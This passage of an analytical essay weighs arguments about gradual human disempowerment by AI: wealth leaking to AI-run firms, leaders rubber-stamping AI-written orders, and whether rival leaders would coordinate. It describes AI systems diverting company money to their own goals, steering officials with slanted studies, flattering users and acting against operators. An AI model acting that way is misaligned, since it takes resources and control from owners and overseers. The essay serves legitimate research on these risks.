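Duvenaud predicts that candidates will promise to keep humans in charge, win elections and then fail to slow automation, because their country can't risk falling behind. He expects voters to try someone else and get the same result. A large country that slowed automation for a decade and stayed secure and prosperous would be good evidence against his view.

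Changes in the law would be especially strong evidence for this view. Duvenaud expects campaigns for AI rights to attract human supporters and eventually win AI systems the right to hold property. He sees an early sign in what happened when OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in 2025. Users who had become attached to the model protested too strongly for the company to ignore. He accepts that this wasn't disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but it did show that people will press for resources to go to an AI system they are fond of.

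Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems need still depends on humans. While that share is large, both sides expect leaders to keep their power, so seeing them keep it is little evidence for either view. If the people at the top can still change their minds and get their way once AI systems can build their own chips and power stations, Davidson was right about them.

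## Whether owning capital keeps its owners in control

Davidson's case that people at the top will keep their power rests largely on ownership. Even if machines do all the work, the argument goes, people will still hold the shares and collect the profits. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks this arrangement would gradually end even if humans owned everything at the start and nobody took anything by force. The process could last decades or centuries, and he expects people to live better than they do now while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

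### Five ways for wealth to slip away

Millidge's first reason is that economic revolutions change what capital is. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, whose yield varied little. Factories were riskier but earned much more, and a successful owner could keep building them, so someone who started with one small mill could overtake a family with a great estate. The most valuable assets of an AI economy may be computing power, AI systems or something that doesn't exist yet, and owners of today's assets may be slow to switch to them.

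Capital owners could try to own a little of everything, but Millidge doubts that anyone can. Small savers are already shut out of many young private firms, and even professional investors can't buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the best firms start with a small loan and pay for each expansion out of profits, so they hardly need outside money and have little reason to sell stakes to investors.

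The third reason is that owners can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose people own all the data centres and rent out computing power at $100 an hour. One AI-run business can earn $105 from that hour and another can earn $180, but the owners can't tell which is which. If they raised the price to $180, they would lose the first customer and take in less overall, so they charge both $100, and the second business keeps $80. Millidge calls this value leakage, meaning that part of the new wealth escapes its original owners and others accumulate it, here AI systems or the organisations they run. In his account, feudal landlords lost very little this way because they knew roughly what each field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it, but nobody knows a new industry that well.

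The fourth reason is that growth dilutes the owners' share. Even if they capture 99% of new wealth, newcomers get the other 1% and reinvest it. This repeats in each round of growth, and the rounds are shorter when the economy grows faster.

Finally, managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do. Someone with savings in 500 companies has little reason to study any one of them, and can usually only help stop the worst abuses. Millidge expects this to get much worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than investors and work in industries that investors don't understand. Owners could then lose control while still owning nearly everything.

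The first two reasons explain why particular owners fall behind, but they don't show that humans as a group will. If other people own the new firms, wealth has only moved from some people to others. Humans as a group fall behind only if the newcomers who keep the $80 are AI systems.

### What happened to the landowners

Millidge, like Duvenaud, cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Its members once owned most of the capital, but within 100 to 200 years they became a minor force at best, in many countries without anyone having to fight them.

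Historians mostly agree that Britain's landowners eventually lost their wealth and political power, but the decline started late. *Men of Property* (1981), W. D. Rubinstein's study of the estates of the very rich, found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's wealthiest people until about 1880. By then factories had been using steam engines for roughly a century. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) also dates the collapse from around the 1880s. As late as 1902 the prime minister was a marquess who governed from the House of Lords.

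Industrialisation made many landowners richer at first, because some had coal under their fields and others had fields at the edge of a growing city. The Grosvenor family owned the land that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still one of the richest in Britain. These families didn't need to understand the new industries to profit from them, because they owned something scarce that the industries needed.

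Landowners then lost income and political power at about the same time. Railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies, which cut the rents that English farmers could pay. Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884. In 1894 it introduced a new death duty with a top rate of 8%, which rose to 40% by 1919. In 1911 it took away the Lords' power to veto most laws. The cheap grain fits Millidge's account, since a new form of capital made an old one less valuable, but voters and politicians brought about the other changes.

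The British aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were also human. Their case is good evidence that a group can own most of a country's capital and still lose its position, but weak evidence that the next winners won't be human. The precedent would point to universal disempowerment only if AI systems took the place of the industrialists, who could own property, rather than that of their steam engines.

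One critic of the argument prefers a different picture of the aristocracy, in which a few nobles make the law so complicated and full of loopholes that the other nobles lose out through legal means. AI would play the role of the clever lawyer, and power would become concentrated among a few people.

### What a small leak does over time

The dilution argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose humans start with all the wealth and a fraction *l* of their share leaks to AI systems in each round of growth. After *n* rounds their share is

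(1 − l)ⁿ

If 1% of humans' share leaks away each round, they still hold about 90% of it after 10 rounds, but only about 49% after 70. If a round takes a year, 70 rounds take a lifetime. If very fast growth shortens a round to a month, they take less than six years.

People could get much richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. If total wealth grows 20% in each round and humans lose 1% of their share, human wealth still grows by 18.8%. Someone who looked only at their own bank balance would never notice the relative loss.

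But a leak need not drain the whole tank if people can get some of the wealth back, for example through taxes. If they recover a fraction *r* of what AI systems hold in each round, the human share stops falling once the two flows are equal, which happens at

r ÷ (l + r)

If humans lose 1% of their capital to AI systems each period and recover 2% of what those systems hold, they end up with two thirds of the total. Although the recovery rate is higher, humans can recover little while AI systems hold little.

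This assumes that people's ability to take wealth back stays constant. It might weaken as their share of wealth falls, since it is harder to tax those who have become more powerful than you. Suppose instead that the recovery rate is proportional to the share humans hold, at 2% when they hold nearly everything and 1% when they hold half. A 1% leak then brings their share down to half, and a leak of 2% or more eventually leaves them with nothing.

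| Leak per round | Human share after 70 rounds with no recovery | Long-run share if people always recover 2% | Long-run share if recovery weakens as the human share falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 1% | 49% | 67% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 35% | 57% | 25% |
| 2% | 24% | 50% | 0% |
| 3% | 12% | 40% | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate and neither would stay constant. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value that today's economy creates, but the rest goes to other people, such as founders, workers and customers. The share that goes to AI systems could be zero even if newcomers captured half of all new wealth.

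### Can AI systems get rich without owning anything?

An AI system can't open a bank account in its own name, and what it earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. Davidson builds on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he sees two ways the human share could fall. The first is that AI systems could receive wages and the right to keep them, though he doesn't see why competition would force owners to pay AI systems. The second is that poorly aligned systems could make more and more decisions about what to produce and buy on people's behalf, without serving those people's interests.

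*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a reason why owning capital may not keep its owners in control. It considers a company owned by a human and run by AI systems whose goals differ from the owner's. The owner could take out all the money and close the company. But if the company was doing well, the owner might rationally prefer to pay the systems a salary by letting them use some of its assets for their own goals. Suppose a company earns $100 with an unpaid system and $110 with one that may keep $3. The owner gets $107 by paying, and rivals who refuse to pay fall behind. The owner has then chosen to give the system nearly 3% of the company's income.

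This works only if paying the system makes it perform better. A system that shared its owner's goals would bring in the $110 without being paid. So Davidson is right that competition gives owners no reason to pay a fully aligned AI, but it could give them a reason to pay one that is useful and somewhat misaligned.

AI systems could also gain control of wealth without any change in the law, which is Davidson's second route. For example, the freight company's system might spend $1 million of the company's money on computers and use them for its own purposes. The owners would still legally own the computers, and the accounts would show an investment, so a ban on AI ownership would not prevent this.

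His argument that competition among copies would push AI wages down to running costs works well for routine labour, but less well for a system that has something others can't copy, such as private customer records or a secret method.

Small margins could matter too. If a system costs $2 an hour to run and receives $2.02, a million copies working around the clock would save about $175 million a year. This is a tiny leak in a large economy, but the arithmetic above holds even for a small leak, as long as the savings compound and nobody takes them back.

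Davidson's worst case for leaders shows how heavily this reply depends on AI systems being loyal. He suggests that if economic or military competition became ferocious, leaders could wait it out in a bunker and later control the resources their AI delegates had won. The delegates would have to hand over everything to people who had not helped and couldn't force them to. Perfectly loyal systems would do so, but without that loyalty, legal title alone would do little to ensure the handover.

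Mowshowitz questions Trammell and Patel's assumption that humans will remain the owners of capital at all. He argues that people would have to keep making sensible investment decisions when other minds far outmatched theirs, and the law would have to respect their claims without limit, even to whole galaxies. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel treat charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as owners whose wealth might keep growing.

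He argues that if AI systems can't own property, they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working properly in an economy where they do most of the trading. If they can, he expects them to be the best investors and end up with nearly all the capital. They might later agree to seize what humans have left while respecting each other's holdings, just as other rich groups have had their wealth seized after losing power.

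The second half of this dilemma seems much stronger than the first. A purchasing manager can spend a company's money without owning any of it, and an AI system could do the same for a human-owned company, so owners don't have to choose between giving AI systems property and giving up trade. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build independent AI agents when people could build ones that serve them. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile humans or a slow increase in autonomy that nobody quite decided on.

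### Taxes and honest advisers

If AI systems come to hold wealth, people could tax it, as Davidson suggests. Suppose AI systems earn 20% a year on their wealth and reinvest all of it, while human wealth grows at 15%. A 50% tax on the AI systems' income would cut the growth of their wealth to 10%, and the human share would rise instead of falling, even before anyone received the revenue.

Arbel and colleagues agree that a state could tax and redistribute the wealth of AI-run companies. They add that taxes might harm the economy less than they do now, because high taxes may lead people to work less, while AI systems may have no preference for leisure. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems might work just as hard but at different things, because whoever directs them would steer them towards activities the tax doesn't cover.

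The harder problem is who would collect the tax. Arbel and colleagues rely on people keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would still hold real power once they no longer supplied the state with wealth or soldiers. If he is right, the last column of the table applies, because people would lose the ability to tax just as they came to need it. But the leak would have to continue for a long time before that happened. While humans still hold 95% of the wealth and run the tax office, they don't need much leverage to tax the other 5%.

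Davidson's remaining reply is that people could have AI systems invest for them. A good AI adviser would deal with two of Millidge's reasons fairly well, because it could study thousands of new firms and read every plan a company's managers produced. The investor who now ignores 499 companies out of 500 could have the AI analyze them all.

It couldn't buy shares in a firm that wasn't selling any, though, or make managers reveal what they preferred to hide. It would also have to be honest, and most clients couldn't check whether it was. A client whose returns last year matched everyone else's learns nothing from that about the fast-growing firms that no human could buy. The client would have lost ground to any other people who owned those firms. If nobody owned them, all human investors would have lost ground together, and comparing their returns would never show it.

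### AI-run companies in the law of 2026

Firms that belong to nobody are a current political issue, and several American states have moved to prevent AI from owning property. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property and make contracts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and by June bills were pending in five more states.

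Some of the bills deal directly with property. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a Missouri bill that would stop AI from holding title to land, intellectual property or digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Anything an AI system produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill was still in a House committee in March, according to the Assembly's website.

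Unlike Millidge, the sponsors mostly worry that companies will blame their software when something goes wrong. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would confirm that AI can't be a person or a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Still, a rule like Ohio's would close the most obvious route for a leak, because it would give every asset a human or corporate owner.

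A state can close that route only for itself. Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system to run a company, but its effect on a company from a place that allowed such appointments is unclear. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes that recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members can leave their governance to software. The Regulatory Review makes the opposite objection to the new laws: because none of them expires or requires a scientific review, they settle the status of future systems that may be very unlike today's.

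Argentina has tried to attract AI-run companies. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and would need no shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version would need a human representative to sign certain documents, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it was set up.

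The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would clearly answer for such a company's decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. President Javier Milei replied in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a company with its own assets gives its victims something to claim. He argued that an AI system would fear bankruptcy more than a human executive fears prison, so it would probably avoid risks and obey the law. He expects many small firms rather than a few dominant ones, because AI makes it easier to start a business.

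Milei has a fair point about victims, but his argument about small firms doesn't address leakage. A thousand small companies without shareholders would take as much wealth out of human hands as a single large one. If such companies really did everything they could to avoid bankruptcy, they would also have a strong reason to build up reserves and pay out as little as possible.

In August, the government backed down from its plan to allow automated companies with no human involvement. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said that these companies would need a responsible person and some human control, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The responsible person could be a legal person, such as another company. Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, reported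 on August 29 that negotiations over the changes were continuing.

Most of this argument was about who is responsible for a company's debts. Who receives its profits is a separate question, and it matters more for the human share of wealth. A human supervisor on a fixed salary could be fully responsible for a company that kept everything it earned.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans must own. A public registry would list the company's owners and hold the digital keys that prove an AI agent may act for the company. When an agent tried to buy something, the seller could check within a fraction of a second whether the agent had permission to spend that much. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

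When critics say that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues reply that the income from automation has to go somewhere, and without a change in the law it may well go to the few firms that develop AI. But their proposal depends on AI managers caring about the company's assets. A fine deters an AI system only if the system would rather have spent the money on its own goals, and that preference also gives it a reason to keep the money from the people who legally own it. The better the deterrent works, the less the money belongs to those owners in practice.

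### Measuring the leak

Current wealth statistics can't show whether any wealth is passing to AI systems. National statistics assign assets only to households, companies, governments and foreigners, and many American states let people set up a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. The A-corp registry would help by requiring disclosure of owners and recording changes of ownership. If it also included financial accounts, it could show how much wealth AI systems manage and for whom.

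The two useful quantities are the rate at which wealth leaves human control and the rate at which it returns. Suppose humans can freely use $900 trillion of the world's wealth, and the other $100 trillion sits in AI-run organisations from which nobody can withdraw it. Leaving growth aside, if $9 trillion moves into those organisations in a year, the leak rate is 1% of the wealth humans can use. If taxes, dividends and closures bring $2 trillion back, the recovery rate is 2% of the wealth the organisations hold. If both rates stayed the same, the human share would fall from 90% and settle at two thirds.

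One year's figures wouldn't settle the argument between Davidson and Millidge, because the recovery rate might change. The human share of wealth would probably stabilise if governments could tax AI-run organisations as easily when they held 20% of the world's wealth as when they held 2%. But if these organisations became harder to tax as they grew richer, Millidge would probably be right, even if humans were losing wealth to them only slowly.

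The investigator would also have to find out which owners can get their money. A company's register might list 10,000 human shareholders while its AI managers find a good reason to reinvest every dollar. It would be better to check whether shareholders receive the money when they vote to withdraw a fifth of the assets against the managers' advice. Regardless of who is listed as the owner, the registry should count the wealth as the shareholders' if they receive it and as leaked if companies keep finding lawful reasons to delay.

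## Whether formal authority stays real when the work is delegated

Shareholders who vote to take money out of a company soon learn whether the vote had any effect. Presidents and chief executives can find it harder to tell whether their authority is real. People carry out most of their orders, but many of those orders are documents that somebody else wrote and they only signed. If AI systems wrote nearly all of them, a leader could keep the office, the salary and the power to sign orders while deciding almost nothing.

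Kulveit thinks leaders already have less control than most people assume. Commenting on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he rejects the idea that a few dozen people control a large state or corporation. He writes that the person nominally in charge is often more of a servant to the institution. He expects AI systems to serve the institution too, so he thinks the people at the top would end up rubber-stamping what the systems produce.

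Davidson asked what would make a government's AI systems favour the state over its highest officials, and why those officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals. If the systems were loyal to the state, he didn't see why they wouldn't pursue its official goals, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit had already given one reason a state might not let its leader set those goals. AI systems that served the American president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Systems that served the state would avoid this, but then perhaps no human would have real power over them.

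### Why leaders sign what others have written

Signing other people's work is often sensible. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who studies the options. The boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she can expect a profit of

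EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is the profit from the option she would like best, and α is the fraction of B she gets on average when the subordinate chooses the option he likes best. The closer α is to 1, the better aligned he is with her.

Suppose the owner of a freight company understands 50% of its decisions well enough to make them herself, her planners understand 80%, and α is 0.9. She then makes 50% of the decisions, the planners make 40%, and nobody knows enough to make the remaining 10%. She earns 86% of the highest possible profit.

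Then she replaces the planners with an AI system that understands every decision, and the business grows so complicated that she understands only 1% of it. If α is still 0.9, she now makes 1% of the decisions but earns just over 90% of the highest possible profit. With an α of 0.5, the same change would cut her profit from 70% of that maximum to about 50%.

An owner with a well-aligned system has lost nothing that Davidson thinks matters. He compares humans making big decisions in such a world to a ten-year-old making them today. But the owner also has less reason to keep checking the system's decisions. In the model, she can expect to gain B(1 − eα) by informing herself about a decision, which is 28% of B with the planners and 10% with the AI system. If α later fell, because the developer changed the system or because she now wanted something else, she might take a long time to notice.

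Aghion and Tirole also find that bosses lose control when they are responsible for too many things or have to decide quickly. AI systems would probably make both problems worse, since they can produce far more proposals than a person can read.

In *Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Max Weber argues that even an absolute monarch can lose to better-informed officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought a constitutional king often had more influence over officials, because he could learn from public criticism what they were doing, while an absolute monarch heard only from the officials themselves.

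Yet Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give officials power. Slaves were indispensable to slave economies and had none. Rulers also found ways to control their experts, such as putting several on a council to check one another, or promoting ambitious juniors in place of officials who resisted. A president could similarly have AI systems from rival developers review each other's plans. This would help only if the systems didn't have the same flaws, and if one could take over another's work without months of disruption.

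### What happened to Britain's kings

Kulveit and Duvenaud compare future leaders to the British monarch. A bill becomes law only when the King assents to it, and people pay their taxes to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit traces that office back to customs collectors from around the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what the collectors charged and could spend the money, but today's King has almost no say in what people are taxed or how the money is spent.

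No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, and she did so on her ministers' advice. In 1867, Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* (2001 edition) that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud worries that people could become a "useless head of state" for a machine economy they don't understand.

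One reader of Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept new limits. James II also defied Parliament and lost the throne in 1688 to a king who gave up most of the royal powers. In France, the revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, the reader argues, British kings gave up what was left when Parliament asked, because they knew what could happen if they refused. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by surrender in the others.

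The same reader also allowed that persuasion could be a gentler cause. Most of the best writers were commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe that the aristocracy should have less power. If AI systems produced most of what people read, they might persuade people to hand power to AI in the same way. But Louis XVI's court read Voltaire partly because no equally witty writer took its side, and AI could write wittily for every side. The reader thinks that even with 1% of the resources, groups that favoured humans might hold people's attention about as well as their opponents.

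Another reader replied that kings had also become less necessary. Medieval kings settled disputes between powerful lords, who accepted royal rule because it helped keep the peace. When later kings nearly had the absolute power they had long claimed, the old reason for having a king disappeared.

An episode from 1834 suggests that rebellion and dependence both mattered. William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, as the law allowed, and made Robert Peel prime minister. Peel couldn't win a majority in the House of Commons and resigned after four months, and the king had to take Melbourne back. Nobody needed to threaten the king's life, because earlier rebellions had left Parliament in control of taxes and the army, and a king could no longer keep a government going without its support. The freight owners who refused to sign a plan and lost two contracts were in much the same position.

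The example of kings therefore partly answers Davidson's question about why leaders wouldn't see the loss coming. Charles I knew what Parliament wanted, and William IV chose his new prime minister himself, but neither could make his decision last. The monarchy also shows that a signature can remain legally necessary for centuries after the signer has stopped deciding anything, and that the signer can live in great comfort.

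The British monarchy is much weaker evidence that power could pass to nobody. Like the aristocrats, the kings lost power to other humans, in their case ministers, members of Parliament and eventually voters. Kulveit's argument needs an institution that keeps running in its own interest even though nobody in it chose that, and the monarchy isn't one.

### Loyalty to a person, an institution or the public

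Suppose a minister wants to cancel a dam that her ministry has been planning for ten years. What happens next depends on whom the ministry's AI systems are loyal to.

If the systems are loyal to her personally, they cancel the dam. They would also hide the cost from parliament or spy on her critics if she asked. Human officials can refuse an illegal order or leak it, so she would have more effective control than any minister today, and everyone else would have less. She would lose control too only if the systems were misaligned with her, or if using them as she liked put her at a competitive disadvantage. Personal loyalty therefore leads most naturally to power concentration, even without misalignment.

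Loyalty to an institution is more ambiguous. Systems that followed the ministry's legal rules would cancel the dam if the law let her cancel it, and would refuse to spy on anyone. Systems that protected the ministry's budget and staff might keep sending her studies that made cancellation look ruinous until she gave up. Human officials sometimes do this too, but she can ask a different official or read the files herself. Davidson argues that a system loyal to the state should protect the state's people. That holds for systems that follow the state's laws and official goals, but Kulveit is worried about systems that protect the institution itself.

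The minister might try to change the systems' goals. If she could do this alone, the systems would really be loyal to her. A careful state would therefore require the consent of others, such as parliament and a court, so that no single person could turn the systems against the public. She would have lost control of the systems, but humans together would still control them. Everyone would be disempowered only if these people couldn't agree, could no longer judge what to change, or found that the changed systems couldn't keep up with rivals.

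Systems loyal to the public would first have to learn what the public wanted. One way is to give each citizen a personal AI representative. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit argues that this would help but wouldn't be enough, because companies and states would have AI systems too, probably stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, since the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap personal AI system would probably lose to the best one the company could buy. The company's systems could also work together towards one goal, while millions of personal systems pursued different ones. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that aims to empower its citizens.

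A reader of his post suggested that the government should run the representatives, give every citizen an equally powerful one, and have them debate like a parliament as large as the population. In the dam example, the public would have effective control if citizens could instruct their representatives and the ministry had to follow the result of the debate. If a single system instead judged for itself what was good for the public, it might choose better than the minister or the voters, but humanity would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because no human would have influenced the choice.

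The dispute over misalignment is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks all humans could lose power even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and handled conflicts between those wishes without doing anything terrible. He accepts that this wouldn't happen if "aligned" had a stronger meaning, such as doing what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson disagrees with him about the weaker meaning. If AI systems handled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

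The dam example supports each of them on one point. The ministry's systems could do exactly what the ministry built them to do and still leave the minister powerless, so Kulveit is right that people can lose power without a technical failure. But for no human to have any power, parliament, the courts and voters would also have to lose control of the systems. By then the ministry would no longer be doing what the people it serves want, which is also a failure of alignment.

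### How people use AI advice now

Most of this is speculation about future institutions, but there is some evidence on how individuals behave when they rely on AI. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill isn't enough, because someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go.

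A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that went against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates of harm are probably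 higher, because many people never notice such a mistake or don't return to tell the chatbot.

The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

These rates are weak evidence of how often leaders lose control. The study covered single conversations with consumers, so it would miss a minister who gradually stops checking good advice. Leaders also have staff and opponents who point out their mistakes. Much of the work that institutions delegate is probably closer to software than to relationship advice, which suggests a low rate, but decisions about war or welfare depend on values at least as much as decisions about a breakup do.

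Even low rates could matter for heavy users. Someone who has ten conversations a day for two years has 7,300 in total, and at the 0.048% rate would act on a distorted belief three or four times. The rate surely varies, because it was higher among people who were in distress or treated the AI as an authority. But if a heavy user is a president, acting on a single distorted belief could harm millions.

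Users' ratings may be more relevant to Davidson's argument. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Davidson expects leaders to want truthful AI advisers, but even leaders who want them in principle may, like other users, prefer answers that flatter them.

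Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*. But when AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, sent his ministry a freedom of information request, the ministry replied that he did not use chatbots. The two statements may rest on different ideas of what counts as official use. Still, outsiders can hardly judge how much a minister depends on AI if they can't find out whether he uses it.

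### Delegation inside AI companies

As of late 2026, the leading AI companies delegate most of their code writing and a growing share of their research to AI. That share will probably keep rising, at least at Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI.

Delegating coding to AI transfers a lot of work but not necessarily much control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the amount of code that AI writes measures how much the subordinate does, not how often the boss understands a proposal or would overrule it. Engineers can also check much of the code by running it, without reading every line. A research plan is harder to check, because a bad one may take months to fail. If executives can still decide which models to train, and can stop a project whose AI-written plan they dislike, they have kept the authority that matters most. But AI agents have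 sometimes acted against their operators' wishes, so the right to give an order doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it.

A high approval rate can't show whether managers have started to rubber-stamp, since they would also approve nearly everything if the plans were good. A company could find out by mixing 100 deliberately flawed plans with the real ones each year. If its managers caught 90 of them at first and only 40 two years later, they would have lost much of their ability to judge what they sign.

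## Whether the winners would see the loss coming and stop it

Managers who can no longer judge the plans they sign might still notice that they are losing control, and agree with their rivals to leave more decisions to humans. Davidson expects the people at the top to manage something like this, which is one of his main reasons for doubting that every human group will lose power.

### Why a few leaders might manage it

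In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that few people would have to agree, because only dozens run the leading states and AI companies. All of them would lose if nobody acted, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. Governments can force companies to comply, and AI systems could help with the negotiations.

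Davidson also thinks a slow loss is easier to stop than a fast one. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but gradual disempowerment would take years, and people could study it as it happened with far better AI than they have now. He therefore sees little need to work on the problem yet.

Waiting makes sense only if leaders can still act once the problem is obvious. The freight owners had no reason to panic in any single quarter, and by the time they refused a plan, refusing was already expensive. Hadshar, who worries more about power concentration, told Qureshi that she isn't counting on people suddenly becoming sensible about such dangers, because they haven't in the past.

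### Two companies deciding how much to delegate

Davidson calls the leaders' situation an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two freight companies each decide once a year whether to keep people checking their AI system's important decisions or to delegate everything. The table shows what one company gets, counting everything its owners care about, including their control of the company.

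| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival delegates everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its checks | R = 3 | S = −4 |
| Company delegates everything | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for cooperating. T is the temptation, the gain from delegating everything while the rival is still careful. P is the punishment when both companies delegate everything, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for a company that stays careful alone.

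If the companies made this choice only once, each would do better by delegating, whatever the other did. It would get 5 instead of 3 if its rival was careful, and 1 instead of −4 if its rival wasn't. Both would therefore delegate and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been careful.

Repeating the choice can change this. Suppose the companies agree to keep their checks, and each will delegate everything for good if the other ever cheats. Let δ be the weight an owner puts on next year compared with this year. Keeping the agreement is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating is worth T in the first year and P in every later year, or T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

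δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With the numbers in the table, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6. If T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75, so owners must be more patient to keep the agreement when the prize for cheating is bigger.

The weight an owner puts on the future, δ, also depends on whether the owner expects the game to continue. An owner who cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 40% chance that the company will be sold by then, has a δ of 0.6. That is enough when T is 5 but not when T is 9.

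Even above the threshold, whether the companies cooperate depends largely on what each expects the other to do. If each expects the other to delegate everything, both will, and neither can do better by being careful alone.

The threat of retaliation also works only if the rival can still retaliate. Suppose one year of full delegation would put a company permanently ahead. It would then get 5 every year instead of 3, so its owner would gain by breaking the agreement, however patient they were. Cheating would be more attractive to a patient owner, who cares more about the later years, when the company would still be ahead.

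Even a chance of a permanent lead weakens the agreement. If the chance is 25%, the cheater expects an average of 2 a year after the first year, instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 50%, the average is 3, the same as under cooperation, and the cheater also keeps the first year's extra gain. When T is 9, a 25% chance is enough to ruin the agreement.

Freight companies probably can't get a permanent lead this way, but an AI company that uses its models to build better ones might. Davidson's comparison therefore fits the AI companies less well than it fits most other early winners, unless the AI companies' lead is also temporary.

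### What could stop them from agreeing

Leaders who want an agreement still have to divide what they gain from it. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, replying to Davidson, pointed out that there is usually no clearly correct way to do this. In the example, cooperation raises the companies' total from 2 to 6. If the stronger company insists on 4 and leaves its rival 2, the rival's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. AI companies could have the same argument over a slowdown, because the leading company would want to stay ahead and the others would want time to catch up.

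Distrust is a more serious obstacle, which Davidson raises as an objection to his own view. One country's AI system could verify that another country's system will keep a promise only by inspecting that system's code and training data. The second country would fear that the inspector was passing on its secrets, and nobody would have verified the inspector either. The strongest guarantees might require giving military power to an AI system, which leaders have good reason to refuse.

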